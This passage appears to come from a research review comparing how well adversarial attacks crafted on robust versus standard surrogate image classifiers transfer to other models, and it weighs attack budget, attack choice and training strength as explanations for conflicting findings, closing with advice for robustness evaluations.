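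Springer and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on ImageNet. They perturbed 990 pictures so that their activations in a surrogate network imitated those of ten other pictures, then checked whether the activations also matched in a different network. In VGG-16, the average cosine between the two sets of activations was 0.33 with the standard surrogate, 0.53 with a surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained with a budget of 5. They attribute the fall to very robust networks ignoring many non-robust features, which is similar to the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues. More robust surrogates did substantially better against robust targets, while attacks from the standard surrogate failed to transfer to them.

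Shared features could explain these results, but the experiments don't isolate their effect. The balance between smoothness and alignment that Zhang and colleagues describe would produce the same rise and fall.

### Better attacks from a matching surrogate

The later studies mostly use classifiers with much stronger adversarial training. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine untargeted attacks on 181 classifiers, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their robust models came from RobustBench, and for each dataset they used three as surrogates: the least robust, the median and the most robust under AutoAttack.

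Standard surrogates were far better against standard targets. Averaged over the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, they raised the error of standard targets from 6.0% to 77.4%, while the median robust surrogate raised it to 26.8%. The median robust surrogate was better against robust targets, raising their error from 12.3% to 21.3%, compared with 14.8% for standard surrogates. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the differences were smaller.

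One of the nine attacks, LGV, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, then attacks the resulting networks. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error of standard targets to 95.5%, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%. Against robust targets, LGV reached only 16.1%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness. They didn't measure this, but it would explain why the robust surrogate behaved like a standard one.

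They also asked whether more robust surrogates work better against robust targets. They ranked 68 robust CIFAR-10 models, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack the other robust models. The correlation between the surrogate's robust accuracy and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. So a surrogate's robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its attacks transfer, although ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result is compatible with the rise and fall that Springer and colleagues found, which concerns standard targets and includes surrogates with hardly any robustness.

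### Robust surrogates ahead on both kinds of target

Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates did better than standard ones against standard targets too. They used standard versions of 36 network designs and adversarially trained a second version of each with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. In the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small designs to attack both versions of eight larger ones on 2,000 ImageNet images.

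Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), had a budget of 16/255. At each step it averages the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the current image, then combines the result with the directions of earlier steps. The table shows the average accuracy of the targets. The first row is calculated from the paper's figures for the individual models.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Robust targets |
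|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates are much more effective than standard ones against robust targets but only modestly more effective against standard targets, where the choice of surrogate design matters at least as much. Attacks from the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced accuracy on standard targets to 22.8%, lower than attacks from robust versions of the other three designs did (23.6% to 34.9%).

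The robust version of a surrogate produced more damaging attacks than the standard version on the same standard target in 27 of 32 cases. In three of the five exceptions, the surrogate and target came from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Such networks probably have well-aligned gradients already, so the alignment lost by making the surrogate robust could outweigh the smoothness gained.

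Awad and colleagues argue that robust surrogates do better overall because robust networks use the same meaningful parts of objects. For a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responded to feathers and patches of background. A few example pictures are weak evidence for a general mechanism, and a gradient that people can recognise isn't necessarily the best for predicting another network's mistakes.

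### Transfer under stricter tests

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that untargeted attacks at 16/255 can exaggerate transfer. A perturbation that large might degrade an image enough for every classifier to mislabel it, even if they share no particular weakness. Their main test therefore uses a budget of 4/255. It includes only images that every model labels correctly before the attack, so that existing mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

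They tested four designs, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, each in a standard and a robust version. In transfers between robust classifiers of different designs, plain PGD succeeded on 5.8% of pictures on average, and OPS, an attack designed to transfer well, on 5.9%. These rates are low partly because the targets are hard to fool. Even white-box PGD, which uses the target's own gradients, succeeded on only 14% to 42% of pictures. The transfer success rate was 12% to 23% of the white-box rate, depending on the target.

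In attacks on the robust ResNet-50, surrogates with similar training worked better than one with the same design. PGD on the standard ResNet-50, which has the same design, fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures, while PGD on the other three robust classifiers fooled it on 7.1% on average. With OPS, the figures were 2.2% and 7.9%.

In the opposite direction, PGD examples made on the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images. An obvious reason for the gap between 0.4% and 5.6% is that the standard model is easier to fool, but the robust surrogate's smoothness may also help the attack transfer.

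Wang and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients. For each pixel value, they recorded whether raising it would increase, decrease or barely change the loss. The maps were similar across robust classifiers of different designs but almost unrelated across standard ones. Attacks generally transferred better between classifiers with more similar maps.

The pattern also held for systems that answer questions about pictures. With the rest of the system fixed, attacks made with a standard CLIP image encoder succeeded against robust encoders on at most 0.6% of pictures, while attacks made with one robust encoder succeeded against another on 6.0% to 11.8%.

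### What could explain the disagreement

In all three recent studies, robust targets were more vulnerable to robust surrogates than to standard ones, but the findings for standard targets conflict. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost, after subtracting the errors they already made on clean pictures. The rows for Fenaux and colleagues are averages over nine attacks and use the median robust surrogate.

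| Study | Attack budget | Standard surrogate, standard target | Robust surrogate, standard target | Standard surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, robust target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |

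Errors on clean pictures can't explain the disagreement, because both kinds of surrogate attack the same targets, so the starting accuracy is the same. But these errors do affect Awad and colleagues' claim that attacks between robust models are the strongest of all because they leave only 13.2% accuracy. The robust targets started 14 points lower than the standard targets, and both lost almost exactly the same number of points. The robust targets lost more as a share of their clean accuracy, 80% against 66%, so whether the claim holds depends on the measure.

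**Attack budget** is the explanation with the most direct support. In the ImageNette results of Zhang and colleagues, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 put the most heavily trained surrogate ahead of the standard one. The budget also strongly affects transfer between robust models. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 4/255 to 16/255, average success rose from 5.8% to 37.2% with PGD and from 5.9% to 48.5% with OPS. But nobody has tested the models of Fenaux and colleagues at 16/255 or those of Awad and colleagues at 4/255, so it is uncertain whether the budget explains the whole reversal.

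**Choice of attack.** In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the choice of attack rarely changed which surrogate did better. Against standard targets, standard surrogates beat robust ones with eight of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and all nine on ImageNet. MIG wasn't one of the nine, so it could be an exception. However, MIG averages gradients over brightness levels, which should mostly help standard surrogates because their gradients change faster. That would narrow the robust surrogate's lead.

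The choice of attack can still greatly change the gap between robust and standard surrogates. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues fooled three standard targets on 78.3% of images using PGD on a robust Swin-B, but on only 6.2% using PGD on a standard ResNet-50. With OPS instead of PGD, the standard ResNet-50 reached 71.9%, and a standard ConvNeXt-B reached 95.5% against a slightly different set of standard targets. Using only PGD would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of robust surrogates.

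Awad and colleagues adversarially trained their robust networks with half the perturbation budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, these networks keep 5.5% to 19.0% accuracy, compared with nearly 60% for the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. The weaker training might have preserved more of the features that standard target models use.

The evidence for this is mixed. Springer and colleagues varied only the training budget and found that weaker training helped, at least below a certain point. But an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows an ℓ2 change of about 3 in an image of this size, far above the ℓ2 budget of 0.1 that worked best in their experiments. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the least robust surrogate did slightly worse against standard targets than the most robust one on both datasets, although those surrogates also differ in other ways. Training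 strength could contribute to the disagreement, but no experiment has tested its effect at both small and large attack budgets on the models in question.

Weak training probably explains part of the robust targets' collapse to 13.2%. The attack budget was eight times the budget they were trained with, so they had little protection against it.

The visible distortion caused by large perturbations can't fully explain why attacks from robust surrogates transfer better. With the same size limit of 16/255, perturbations from standard surrogates lowered the accuracy of Awad and colleagues' robust targets by 16 points, while those from robust surrogates lowered it by 51. General damage to the image is an even worse explanation for the targeted results of Springer and colleagues, because it would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

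A subtler version of the objection, and one harder to dismiss, is that perturbations from robust surrogates may damage the content of a picture more than other perturbations of the same size, because robust surrogates have gradients that follow visible parts of objects. If so, some of the targets' errors would be reasonable responses to a damaged picture. None of the four studies tested this by asking people to label the perturbed pictures, so it remains a conjecture.

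### Choosing surrogates for an evaluation

Tests that use only standard surrogates overstate how well robust models resist transferred attacks. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack from a standard surrogate raised the error of robust CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points, while the best attack from a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. On ImageNet, the increases were 3.7 and 8.1 points. The same pattern appears at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how the disagreement about standard targets is resolved.

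An evaluation of a robust model should therefore include robust surrogates, preferably several, because their robust accuracy isn't enough to tell which one's attacks will transfer best. For a standard model, a standard surrogate is usually the harder test at small perturbation budgets, but at 16/255 either kind may be harder. Every evaluation should either report clean accuracy with each result or use only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

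Because matching matters, a company might also want to hide that its model is robust. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender chooses a standard or robust target and the attacker chooses a standard or robust surrogate. With VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, a target that the attacker knows is robust has an average error of 36.4%. If the defender instead secretly uses a standard model about 22% of the time, the attacker can't always match it, and the average error falls to 36.1%.

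Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but their figures support this only in a narrow sense. Across all the attacks, secrecy reduced error by at most 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, it reduced error by nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Using a robust model matters far more, since VNI-FGSM causes 58.2% error on ImageNet when the attacker knows the target is standard.
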